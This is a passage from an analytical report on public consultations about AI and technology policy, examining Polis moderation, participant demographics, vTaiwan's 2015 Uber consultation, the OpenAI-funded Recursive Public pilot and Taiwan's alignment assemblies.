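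A high rejection rate can have causes other than bias. In the British consultation, moderators accepted only 35 of the 659 submissions, but 52% were gibberish or plainly irrelevant, such as "this is boring". Moderators also left out statements that repeated an earlier point and most that strayed from the topic.

In Gelauff's data, statements that moderators removed after at least ten votes from other people had agreement 9.3 percentage points lower than comparable statements in the same conversation. Most of the difference came from extra passes. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could be chance. This fits with moderators removing unclear statements more than unpopular ones. But when a moderator rejects a proposed AI rule before anyone sees it, there are no votes from which to judge the decision.

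### Age, class and activity

We can't tell from this who the active participants were, because Gelauff's files contain no ages, occupations or other personal details. Polis data commonly lack such details. Bowling Green, Kentucky, held an open consultation on the town's future in 2025, and its report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. It describes the participants as local residents but notes that the organisers stored no demographic data. Researchers studying public meetings can sometimes find out more about who takes part. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared speakers at Californian city council meetings with registered voters and found that the speakers tended to be older, whiter, more liberal, more often male and more likely to own their homes.

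The British consultation is a rare case where researchers could link Polis activity to demographics. In June 2020 Dynata, a survey company, asked people about their background and then sent them to Polis with an ID that linked the two sets of answers. Of the 1,215 people who took part, 997 returned to finish the survey and formed the sample. Participants were paid a small amount and told to vote on every available statement, but writing their own was optional.

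| Group | Votes per person | Constructive statements per 100 people | Accepted statements per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class (ABC1) | 34 | 24 | 3.6 |
| Working class (C2DE) | 36 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Aged 16–24 | 32 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | 29 | 16 | 4.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 38 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Aged 45–54 | 38 | 27 | 2.3 |
| Aged 55–64 | 34 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Aged 65 and over | 37 | 31 | 3.5 |

Working-class participants voted and wrote about as much as middle-class ones, yet moderators accepted their statements about half as often. People aged 25 to 34 wrote the least and had the most accepted. These rates rest on small numbers, with roughly 20 accepted statements from middle-class participants and nine from working-class ones, so chance could explain much of the difference. Smith and colleagues also note that Dynata recruited younger people first, when fewer points had already been made.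 But they do not rule out prejudice by the two moderators, who were themselves roughly in the 25 to 34 age group.

The recruitment order affected the votes too. Younger participants had less chance to vote on statements that arrived later in the week. The researchers weighted the sample to match the UK population by age, class, past votes and other characteristics, but not separately for each statement. The people who voted on a particular statement may therefore not match the population, even if the sample as a whole does.

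Age and class were also related to the opinion groups. Polis sorted participants into three groups. In the smallest, 52% were aged 16 to 34, compared with 32% of the whole sample. Members of that group passed on 30% of their votes, compared with 11% in each of the other two. Since a pass lowers group-aware consensus as much as a disagreement does, younger people's uncertainty would have lowered the scores. Another 81 participants belonged to no group, even though they were paid to vote.

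A Swiss experiment with a different tool shows more closely how joining differs from taking an active part. Gianola, Wyss and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering local citizens*, invited 9,000 randomly chosen voters in Köniz to help write a questionnaire for election candidates. Participants rated political themes and questions, and could propose their own. Ten randomly chosen participants reviewed each proposal, which stayed on the site if a majority approved.

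Only 1,079 people, or 12%, took part. They were more interested in politics than Swiss voters in a separate survey and more likely to have higher education. Of the participants, 45.1% placed themselves on the political left and 10.7% on the right. The differences in age and sex were smaller, with men making up 51.3% of participants and 47.2% of those invited.

Among participants, age and sex did not predict who wrote proposals or comments. Contributors were more confident in their own political abilities than people who only rated questions, trusted politics less, and were less likely to have a full-time job. Ten percent of participants submitted a proposal, compared with the 15.8% who wrote statements in Gelauff's data.

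The British and Swiss results suggest that people of different ages and classes can be similarly active once they have joined. But both exercises invited particular people and offered them a reward, a small payment in Britain and a prize draw in Switzerland. People who follow an open link about AI usually have neither a personal invitation nor a reward, so age and class could have more effect on whether they stay and write. In the Swiss exercise, people who wrote also differed in trust from those who stayed quiet, even where their age and sex did not differ, so checking demographics alone would not be enough.

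## vTaiwan's ride-hailing consultation

The best-known Polis conversation also lacks data on its participants' ages and occupations. In the summer of 2015, people in Taiwan voted on how the government should regulate UberX, a service in which drivers without a professional licence carried Uber's customers in private cars. vTaiwan, the volunteer project that ran the vote, combined Polis with face-to-face meetings, and did much the same when it began working on AI in 2023. Writers on Polis often cite the Uber case as vTaiwan's greatest success, so it is a good test of how much an open consultation can show about a country.

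### How vTaiwan works

In spring 2014, student-led protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade deal with Beijing. Barry's article *vTaiwan* (2016) describes strangers debating policy in the streets outside while volunteers broadcast the discussions. That December, Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to a hackathon held by g0v, a community of Taiwanese programmers and activists. She asked for a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy, and promised that the government would be bound by the popular will expressed there.

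The volunteers built vTaiwan (the v stands for "virtual") and kept control of its procedures. Tsai made sure ministries answered questions within seven days. The first consultation, on company law, used an ordinary online forum and drew about 200 suggestions. Three volunteers had to work full-time to moderate the forum, so vTaiwan switched to Polis. Uber was vTaiwan's twelfth topic.

g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* divides the process into four stages:

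1. **Proposal.** The organisers define the issue, identify the people with a stake in it and publish background material.
2. **Opinion.** Participants vote and write statements in Polis.
3. **Reflection.** Scholars and officials respond to the results in a broadcast meeting. Stakeholders then meet in person, with facilitators from g0v and the government.
4. **Legislation.** The government adopts the points of agreement, or explains one by one why it cannot yet do so.

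Polis therefore supplied an agenda for the meetings, and the negotiation came afterwards. The original invitation, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), linked to reference material and told participants that the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond before deciding whether to open the next stage.

The dispute was already heated by then. Tang, a programmer who helped build vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalled that taxi drivers had tolerated Uber while it charged more than they did. UberX was cheaper, partly because its drivers paid no tax and its passengers had no insurance. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded that it declare the service illegal.

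### When people voted, and how many

Published dates for the consultation vary. *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, appeared in 2018, three years after the vote. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, by the vTaiwan contributor Peter Jia Wei Cui, puts the consultation in 2019, perhaps through confusion with a later dispute over Uber.

Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* uses daily voting records that a Polis data scientist helped them collect. The moderator entered the first statement on 30 June 2015, official voting began on 15 July, and the records end on 14 August.

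The number of participants also depends on the source:

| Source | Participants | Votes | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moats and Tseng | 1,737 | 47,539 | 196 |
| Polis report, as noted in *Independent Research* (2022) | 4,844 | 51,258 | 197 |
| g0v | More than 4,000 | Not given | Not given |

The Polis report lists 3,107 more participants than Moats and Tseng but only 3,719 more votes, or little more than one vote per extra person. Many of the extra people probably opened the conversation and left, or visited after the official vote had ended. About 1,700 is therefore a better estimate of how many people actively participated. The report places only 1,275 people in opinion groups, so any agreement between the groups is based on the votes of roughly that many people.

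### How participants arrived

vTaiwan distributed its Polis conversations through Facebook advertisements and stakeholder networks, according to Barry, and some g0v members took part in most of them. For the Uber case, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* adds that facilitators contacted Uber drivers, taxi companies and policymakers.

None of these sources records how many people came by each route, but the data contain a clue. Polis numbered participants in the order they arrived, and Moats and Tseng give the number of each statement's author and the time of writing. An author numbered 1,324 must have arrived after more than 1,300 others. These are the highest numbers at several points in the consultation, with the times converted from Pacific to Taiwanese time:

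| Time in Taiwan | Highest author number so far |
|---|---|
| 17 July, 17:47 | 158 |
| 22 July, 14:41 | 533 |
| 24 July, 12:22 | 1,052 |
| 29 July, 12:56 | 1,324 |
| 29 July, 14:39 | 1,440 |
| 29 July, 15:12 | 1,937 |
| 30 July, 02:46 | 2,354 |
| 7 August, 12:56 | 2,582 |

The highest number had been rising by about 100 a day, but it rose by about 1,000 in the 14 hours after midday on 29 July, and about half of that rise came in 33 minutes. Something clearly sent many people to the page that afternoon, though the numbers probably include visitors who never voted, because they eventually pass 1,737.

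A message from Uber to its customers, a news report or a popular Facebook post could have caused the rush, but the data do not show which. Of the 15 statements submitted during the rush, about half praised Uber or asked the government to legalise it, while one asked for Uber to face the same rules as taxis. The group that favoured regulating or suspending Uber was larger in the first few days, but the pro-Uber group was larger by the end.

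An outside campaign could have changed which side had a majority of participants. It would have had less effect on a consensus score that counts each group equally, because a thousand new Uber supporters would mostly have joined the same group. They could still have written statements, shifted the boundary between the groups and changed how much their own group agreed with each proposal.

### What is known about the participants

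Moats and Tseng describe the participants as diverse, mentioning passengers, drivers and concerned citizens. Their data contain no personal information to support this, so nobody can calculate the participants' average age or the share who had been to university.

The moderator tried to identify some occupations. The first statements put to the vote included "I am a Taxi driver", "I am a Uber driver" and "I have used Uber app/service". Agree votes would have shown which participants had a direct interest, but the moderator later removed the two statements about drivers. The statement about using Uber and "I have an occupational driving license" stayed. Votes on these are the closest thing to a record of occupation, though they would only cover people who saw the statements and answered truthfully.

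Barry gives some idea of the community around vTaiwan. People who attended g0v's summits were mostly mid-career technology and creative professionals with strong technical skills. The people who voted on Uber could have been quite different from these regulars, because fewer than 200 may have joined by the third day and most joined later in waves.

### Four groups become two

Polis divided participants into four groups on 15 July, three on 16 July and two on 17 July. Few people had joined by then, and although many more joined later, there were still two groups at the end. Moats and Tseng obtained these daily groups from a recalculation by the Polis data scientist, so they may differ slightly from what participants saw on screen.

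Polis's developers called the groups pro-Uber and anti-Uber, but Moats and Tseng found much more overlap than these names suggest. Many people in the "anti" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and some were open to giving the company time to comply with the law. They objected to legalising Uber in its existing form. Many people in the "pro" group wanted Uber to insure its drivers and passengers and to follow local rules.

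Moats and Tseng reached this view by drawing a network that connected each participant to the statements they agreed with. They acknowledge that leaving out disagree votes could make the participants look less divided than they were. Still, vTaiwan was looking for shared agreement on some points, and Moats and Tseng's reading of the statements also supports this view.

The question may have encouraged two camps, because it asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies, which people could answer yes or no. Moats and Tseng also noticed that participants split into two groups slightly before the statements became more plainly for or against Uber. They suspect that displaying two separate groups hardened the division, but could not tell whether it did or whether the votes had revealed the division before the statements did.

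### Who wrote the statements

Participants can reword their proposals to win support from the other side, and participant 1,084 may have done this. On 25 July, the participant wrote that Uber was safer and better than taxis, and the moderator removed the statement. Two days later, they wrote that the government should improve the quality and management of taxis, which "can offer a great service just as Uber". Supporters of either side could agree with the second statement. The participant's reason for the change is unknown.

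Most of the visible rewording, however, came from the moderator. Moats and Tseng list 145 of the 196 statements with their authors and moderation status:

| Author | Submitted | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator, by the opening day | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Moderator, during voting | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Participants | 99 | 63 | 36 |

The moderator wrote 44 (55%) of the 80 statements that remained after moderation. Of these, 17 were opening statements, which is not an unusual number, but the other 27 were added later, three times the typical number in Gelauff's data. Moderators also removed 64% of the statements participants submitted, compared with a median of 30.1% in Gelauff's open-ended conversations.

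Many of the 27 were shorter versions of statements the moderator had removed. One participant complained that Uber penalised bad drivers while rude taxi drivers kept their jobs, and said they would not take taxis. Within four minutes, the moderator had replaced this complaint with a proposal that some taxi drivers might support: "I think customers not just the government should be able to rate Taxi cars."

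Other changes altered the meaning of what participants had written. Someone wrote that taxi drivers would find a way to survive, as they had in the past by joining occupational associations. The moderator soon posted a statement that praised Uber for challenging the tradition of having to join these associations. People then voted on an opinion that the original author may not have held.

The moderator also condensed several long complaints about the government's failure to act against Uber into one statement, which said that the government should suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It received more disagree votes than any other statement. Some voters may have objected because it dismissed public consultation, even if they wanted the authorities to enforce the law.

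### What became of the points of agreement

One of the consensus statements was "drivers who carry passengers should all keep accident insurance", according to a screenshot from Polis's publicity that Moats and Tseng reproduce. Tang summarised the agreement as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance.

After the stakeholder meetings, the government pledged to ratify four points, which Barry lists. Comparing them with the statements shows who first raised each subject:

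| Government pledge | Earliest listed statement on the subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must report each ride to the finance ministry for tax | Uber should pay tax where it operates | Moderator, before voting |
| Apps must show the car, driver, estimated fare and customer rating | Uber cars should be clearly marked | Moderator, before voting; a participant later raised ratings |
| Taxis no longer need to be yellow | Taxis should be yellow, to distinguish them from other cars | Moderator, before voting |
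| High-end app-based taxis may operate if they do not undercut existing meters | None proposing this | Possibly the later meetings |

The moderator had thus put three of the four subjects on the agenda before the public began voting. Insurance was also among the opening statements. This weakens the claim that a crowd came up with the regulations, but it doesn't make the agreement false. Participants could have rejected any of these ideas, and the rule on taxi colours ended up the opposite of the moderator's statement.

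The conflict with Uber also continued. In November 2016, Uber wrote an open letter to President Tsai Ing-wen, *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信* (2016), objecting to a proposal by ruling-party legislators to raise fines from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. Wu (2016) reported in *Uber says Taiwan's steps against it hurting citizens* that the authorities also planned to ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores. Uber wanted Taiwan's people to decide whether it could operate, although vTaiwan had consulted the public on this in 2015.

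Heavier fines may have been consistent with the consultation, because its points of agreement set conditions for operating and Tang said that UberX had not yet met them. In 2019 the ministry passed another regulation over Uber's objections, and the company complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments made on a government website.

Some of the 2015 ideas survived. Tang later reported that Uber was operating as a registered taxi fleet that never undercut existing meters, and that taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high. The moderator's opening statements had also included higher prices at peak times. Years of lobbying and enforcement had followed the vote by then, so it is hard to say how much of this outcome came from Polis.

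### Was it Taiwan's consensus?

Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the 1,737 participants were about one in 13,000. They heard about the vote through Facebook, activist networks and interested parties, and a large share joined in a single afternoon. The data can't be used to compare their views with those of other Taiwanese people.

The statements also give some idea of who was missing. Uber had started in Taipei, and only one of the 145 listed statements deals with unlicensed taxis outside the Taipei area. None mentions disabled passengers. Tang later said that the new law allowed care workers in rural areas, many of them immigrants, to form cooperatives that take elderly villagers to hospital. No listed statement raised that need, though officials or others could add it later.

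In *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers told participants that Polis was meant to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count people as an opinion poll would. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Tang similarly argued that senior officials needed to see online commenters as "people with distinct expertise".

For that purpose, the people who could block an agreement had to take part. Tang explained that vTaiwan's legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing, so that the media and parliament could not dismiss the result. Tang also said that the existing process "doesn't work" for Uber. Many taxi drivers were independent and had no single organisation to represent them. In another talk, Tang described reaching these drivers through people with connections to taxi fleets.

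By that test, the consultation partly succeeded. It identified conditions that people on both sides could accept, and the government acted on several of them. But Uber and the authorities were in open conflict a year later, so the consultation had not settled the dispute among those most affected. The result was agreement among people who took part in a consultation about Uber, and it is inaccurate to call it "Taiwan's consensus".

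### vTaiwan after Uber

Jaclyn Tsai's promise to be bound by the result gave people a strong reason to take part. Later, more modest advice on digital democracy, published on the transcript site SayIt, is that a government should treat common ground as an agenda that needs a response, not as a referendum. vTaiwan depends on ministers being willing to respond.

By the end of February 2018, g0v had counted 26 vTaiwan cases, 80% of which had led to decisive government action. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation article, vTaiwan struggled after 2019 as members left, the government turned to other ways of consulting the public, and the pandemic began. Its activities stopped until volunteers relaunched it in 2023, and they were still trying to rebuild its connection with the government.

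*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with more than 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. The legislation figure looks like g0v's count of cases from seven years earlier, a fifth of which had led to no decisive action. The participant figure is also hard to reconcile with Barry, who reported an average of about 1,000 people per issue in Polis, which would be about 26,000 across 26 cases. Barry also reported an average of 20,000 viewers for the broadcasts, so the 200,000 may include viewers.

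Yang and Bachmann's own fieldwork covered a much smaller vTaiwan consultation on how Taiwan should regulate AI. vTaiwan held it in December 2024 with the organisation that manages the country's internet domain names. The online vote drew 104 people, 6% of the number who had voted on Uber. Three days after the count, 44 self-selected participants, some of whom had not voted online, attended a workshop in Taipei. They discussed the most divisive statements and voted on them before and after the discussion.

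The organisers again collected no demographic data. Polis sorted the online participants into five groups, the most it allows, averaging about 21 people each. With groups that small, a few friends who joined and voted alike could decide whether one of the groups supported a proposed rule for AI.

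## The Recursive Public pilot on AI principles

vTaiwan's volunteers first put questions about AI to the vote in 2023, the year they relaunched the project. They worked with Chatham House, a think tank in London, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based in Britain and the United States. In a pilot called the Recursive Public, they asked people in many countries what AI governance should deal with first, and whether AI should answer questions about rights in the same way everywhere. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for it.

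### OpenAI's grant programme

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The announcement listed Polis among its inspirations. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, had visited OpenAI's headquarters earlier that month, according to Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications, and a committee of its employees and outside experts chose the ten teams.

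Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its findings by 20 October, about three months after learning it had won. OpenAI said the results would not be binding for now, and that finding better methods for reaching answers mattered more than the teams' answers themselves.

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a "broadly representative group of people" exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides. In their grant proposal for Recursive Public, vTaiwan and Chatham House planned to recruit through their own networks rather than assemble such a group, because newcomers often lack the skills to take part effectively in a short project. They offered to try a different sample if OpenAI wanted one. They expected to spend about 80% of the grant on technology and facilitation, 15% on events and publishing and 5% on digital infrastructure, and set nothing aside for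 finding participants.

With so little time, it was reasonable to prefer experienced people. But someone who has already taken part in online deliberations probably believes the public should help make policy, which was one of the opinions the pilot would measure.

### What "recursive" meant

Most consultations put one issue to one group over one period and end with one result. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) argued that this doesn't suit AI, because the technology changes so quickly that the result soon goes out of date. It used "recursion" to mean feeding each consultation's results into later ones, and passing them to decision-makers, for as long as the issues keep changing. *Collective intelligence and AI governance* (Luciano, 2023) recounts a talk in which Devine explained that new issues could join the agenda as they arose, and that organisers would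 adapt the results for different audiences.

The pilot was meant to work like this:

1. Participants vote in Polis on what AI governance should deal with first.
2. Analysts and language models summarise the results.
3. The organisers put a contentious subject to a second, narrower vote.
4. They summarise that vote too, and send the results to OpenAI, the participants and the public.

The first question was "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?", in the wording given by mySociety (2024), a British civic technology organisation that hosted a talk on the project. The second was about what principles AI should follow when human rights are at stake but local laws or cultures differ, as on LGBTQ and women's rights, and whether AI's responses should depend on where people use it.

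The pilot barely tested the link between the two rounds. The organisers had copied the second question from OpenAI's list of suggestions into their grant proposal before anyone voted in the first round, and they put it to different people. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a longer project to find out how well the results of one consultation can feed into another.

### Who heard about it and who joined

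The organisers recruited three groups, or cohorts:

| Cohort | People | How the organisers found them | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | Website, social media, direct emails, newsletters and professional contacts | Priorities for AI |
| Youth | 327 | A global youth network at Chatham House | Rights and local differences |
| Taiwan | 212 | Existing networks, social media and direct contact with stakeholders | Rights and local differences |

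The newsletters included those of the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders, the Democracy Network and Effective Altruism London, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Devine and colleagues describe the recruitment as "unfunded snowballing", meaning people passed the invitation on to others they knew. The project's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide (2023) called it "a community of friends from around the world" who worked in government, academia, civil society and industry.

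The three cohorts add up to 1,067 people, which fits the organisers' claim to have engaged more than 1,000. But Devine and colleagues also say "700+" people took part in the online consultations. Only about 40 people attended the one face-to-face meeting, too few to account for the difference. Some people may have signed up without voting, since the proposal planned a short survey before they entered Polis. If 700 people voted, including everyone in the youth and Taiwan cohorts, only about 160 of them were from the international cohort. Devine and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or say how many votes each person cast.

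The Recursive Public gives demographic figures only for the international cohort. Its 528 members came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's population. The other 51 countries supplied an average of about five people each. Around 65% of the cohort were men, and 65% were aged between 25 and 54. By sector, 21% worked in academia or education, 15% in technology and 10% in non-profits. While 52% worked in or around AI, most members rated their own experience as halfway between beginner and expert. If many members never voted, these figures may not describe the voters.

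Language kept many people out. vTaiwan and Chatham House told people on the sign-up form that the deliberations would be in English and that they expected to communicate through Google's services, which mainland China blocks. Taiwan had a separate track, and vTaiwan's transcript of the meeting there is in Chinese. Elsewhere, someone who used ChatGPT every day in Portuguese and read none of these newsletters would probably never have heard of the pilot. Most people without internet access probably wouldn't have heard of it either, though they may still be affected when employers or governments use AI.

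Other grant teams had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that most of the ten teams found it very difficult to recruit people across the digital divide. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave.

Devine and colleagues concluded from the turnout that "a significant proportion of the general public" want to take part in AI governance. The turnout can't support that conclusion, because they do not report how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The turnout does show that a team with no recruitment budget could find several hundred volunteers in a few months.

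### 307 points of agreement

Devine and colleagues called a statement a "firm consensus" if at least 70% agreed, and "super-consensual" if at least 90% did. These percentages appear to be shares of all participants' votes rather than group-aware consensus scores.

| Cohort | Statements | Firm consensus | Super-consensual |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Youth | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
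| Taiwan | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

One of the most popular statements in the international cohort was that global AI regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community, with 83 people agreeing and 4 disagreeing. The cohort also supported education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI (77 to 3), laws to make the use of AI transparent (75 to 6), and governance that considers AI's energy demands and physical infrastructure (68 to 5).

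Participants can easily agree with all of these, because Polis lets someone support 307 priorities without ranking them. The round was therefore better for finding acceptable subjects than for setting an agenda.

The organisers said that the pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a focus on existential risk divided participants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a transcript of the teams' presentations that September. Participants rejected proposals for a world government or a global AI agency, but they supported a permanent international forum on AI regulation.

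### Grouping ideas instead of people

The votes on priorities did not separate participants into distinct opinion groups, so the organisers also used Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute. The tool uses a language model to pick out the main arguments in each text, represents each argument's meaning as a list of numbers, and groups arguments with similar numbers. A language model then suggests a label and a summary for each group. According to the institute's *Talk to the City*, readers can filter the pilot's results by level of consensus.

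Before grouping the statements, the organisers removed any with five votes or fewer, and any on which fewer than 75% of voters gave the same answer. This left 250 of the 389. Six votes is a low minimum. If a large population is evenly split on a statement, and six randomly chosen people each agree or disagree with it, there is a 22% chance that at least five will vote the same way, which is enough to meet the 75% threshold.

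An analyst then interpreted nine clusters, with names such as "Digital Rights", "Geopolitics" and "AI and power". Three were mainly about nature or the environment. Because the clusters group ideas rather than people, a few environmentalists could have written most of the statements in those three, and others could have agreed with them without thinking them especially important. Judging whether the environment was one of participants' chief concerns would require knowing how many different people wrote the statements in each cluster.

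Devine and colleagues hoped that grouping ideas would reduce the risk of obscuring minority opinions. But their 75% rule removes a proposal that a third of participants support and the rest oppose, so someone who reads only the resulting map would not know that this minority existed.

### Should AI adapt to local culture?

The youth cohort voted on the second question for two days. A human analyst found it split, with around half generally in favour of universal principles and half in favour of adapting to local culture or law. These are the votes on four of the statements, leaving out passes:

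| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT should follow local law even in countries that do not respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 28% |
| ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should depend on the country | 55 | 207 | 21% |
| ChatGPT's answers should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries | 144 | 106 | 58% |
| AI should not make decisions when there is an ethical dilemma | 102 | 36 | 74% |

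The first two are listed as examples of division, but participants rejected both by large margins. The count of only two firm consensuses may therefore mislead, because it seems to include only statements that people agreed with, not ones they widely rejected.

Participants were also less neatly divided than "half and half" suggests. At least 24 of the 327 must have supported religious traditions in ChatGPT's answers while opposing different answers on women's rights, because 144 and 207 add up to 351. The actual overlap was probably larger, since not everyone voted on both statements. These people may have wanted AI to respect local customs except where women's rights were at stake.

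Devine and colleagues suggest that consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. The difference between the international and youth cohorts fits this explanation, but the Taiwan cohort considered the same narrow question as the youth cohort and reached firm consensus on 57% of its statements. Taiwanese participants may have agreed more because they shared a country and its laws, or because their statements were easier to agree with. The pilot can't separate these explanations because the two cohorts voted on different statements.

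The organisers also gave the youth results to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which sorted 54 statements into three themes:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

According to Claude's summary, universal principles had "the most consensus". But the summary lists only 203 disagreements across its three themes, while the four statements above have 544 altogether, so its figures can't be the total votes on each theme. Devine and colleagues report that Claude's summaries aligned strongly with the human ones. That may be true of the general themes, but the numbers are unreliable. vTaiwan has since begun asking participants to vote on whether AI-written summaries accurately represent their views, according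 to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

### The meeting in Taiwan

Only the Taiwan cohort had a face-to-face stage. About 40 people discussed data and privacy, bias and discrimination, and whether AI should adapt to local conditions, while others could follow a livestream and comment online. The organisers said that the participants included Indigenous people, recent immigrants and officials from agencies that oversee AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation article also lists engineers, legislators and gender groups. This was a broader mix of interests than recruiting through newsletters could ensure, although 40 people is a very small group.

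Most participants at the meeting agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should. They also disagreed about whether models should adapt their answers to Taiwan, although most thought users should be able to switch between versions. One of the divisive statements in the online vote was about comedians using ChatGPT to write jokes about LGBTQ groups.

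After the meeting, 36 more people joined the online discussion. They made up about a sixth of the cohort if its total of 212 includes them. Some may have heard arguments that earlier voters had not, so the final result may combine opinions from before and after the meeting.

### How different participants might have voted

The pilot had no comparison group, so the effect of who took part can only be inferred. A broader public would probably have given less support to the statement about involving civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community in regulation. Nearly half of the international cohort worked in academia and education, technology or non-profits, so many were voting on whether people like themselves should have a say. Other people might still have agreed, but more might have passed or wanted elected governments to decide. The statement had 95% support, so it could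 have lost many votes and still had a majority.

Support for reflecting religious traditions was much less secure. Another 38 opponents would have produced a tie, and one more active youth organisation could have brought them in. LGBTQ people in very religious countries might have been more likely to oppose the statement, since they could bear the consequences, while older religious people might have supported it. The organisers do not report how many of either group took part. By contrast, 121 more supporters would have been needed for a tie on whether ChatGPT should follow the laws of a country that does not respect human rights.

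The invitations could also have affected how divisive existential risk appeared. Concern about AI causing human extinction is common in effective altruism, so the London newsletter probably brought in people who wanted to prioritise that risk. Without them, the subject might have looked less divisive because fewer participants would have supported prioritising it. If more effective altruists had taken part, prioritising it could have looked like the consensus view.

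### Unequal knowledge and an uncertain audience

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation article, the organisers found that many participants lacked technical knowledge of AI. Contributions varied greatly in depth and expertise when the organisers asked the public for opinions first, but starting with experts might make it harder for other people to join in. They therefore needed introductory material that anyone could understand, and prepared some with experts for the second question. Such material helps people vote on unfamiliar subjects, but it also gives its writers some influence over the votes.

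AI issues were also hard to discuss separately. Bias in a model can come from its training data, for example, and collecting better data raises questions about privacy. Moderators had to keep each discussion focused without hiding these connections.

People also had less reason to take part than in a consultation a government had promised to act on. vTaiwan and Chatham House had expected this problem when they applied for the grant. People in Taiwan saw the pilot as a rare chance to influence a company like OpenAI, but doubted that developers would take their views seriously.

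OpenAI's published response, from January 2024, was mostly about methods. OpenAI cited the Recursive Public as one of three projects designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. It also reported that people consulted by the Recursive Public team and one other team were interested in using AI to improve democracy, but wary of giving AI systems and their developers too much power. Many teams, OpenAI added, had found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which supported the case for recursion.

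OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. It planned further pilots with the grant teams' prototypes but did not promise to adopt the rules their participants had supported. OpenAI was still designing this system in April 2024. It later ran a separate survey about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

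## Taiwan's digital ministry: open Polis rounds, then a random draw

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, ran its own consultations on AI at about the same time as the Recursive Public. In July 2023 it held an open Polis vote, followed by two workshops whose participants were mostly volunteers. In March 2024 it sent text messages to random phone numbers and held an online discussion with 447 people.

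### The alignment assemblies programme

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang launched the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in August 2022, after working at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* explains that they started the programme because only a small share of the people AI will affect make the important decisions about it. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, they expected that the best way to change this would depend on the problem, and planned to test several approaches in pilots.

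The first assembly took place around the Summit for Democracy in March 2023 and used Polis to ask policymakers about generative AI and democracy. In a May 2024 call with British officials and consultants, transcribed on archive.tw, Tang recalled that most delegates wanted to deal first with "information integrity" (the accuracy and reliability of information), reasoning that people who can't coordinate can't deal with AI's other risks. Later assemblies in 2023 included one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic.

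The ministry joined the programme on 25 May 2023. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* describes its goal as letting everyone help decide the direction of AI. *Democratizing AI*, an account by members of the Taiwanese team, lists two narrower purposes: more digital participation in Taiwan and more partnerships abroad.

### The 2023 vote and workshops

The ministry ran its first exercise through the Ideathon, a public competition for ideas. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* reports that 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements by 1 August. On average, each person voted on 21 statements, or about 17% of the total, which is close to typical for Polis. The software placed only 260 people in opinion groups, so more than a third of participants had no effect on any group's level of agreement.

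In *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a speech from that September, Tang said the Polis site now worked with trusted external log-ins to make sure participants were genuine. This makes it harder to vote twice, but it does nothing to attract people who have no interest in AI. The ministry gives no ages or occupations for the voters.

These are some of the results:

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Votes |
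|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources | 95% | Not given | 145 |
| Rules for AI should consider cultures around the world | 88% | Not given | 171 |
| Competition entries may be made with AI and finished in Photoshop | 66% | 15% | 178 |
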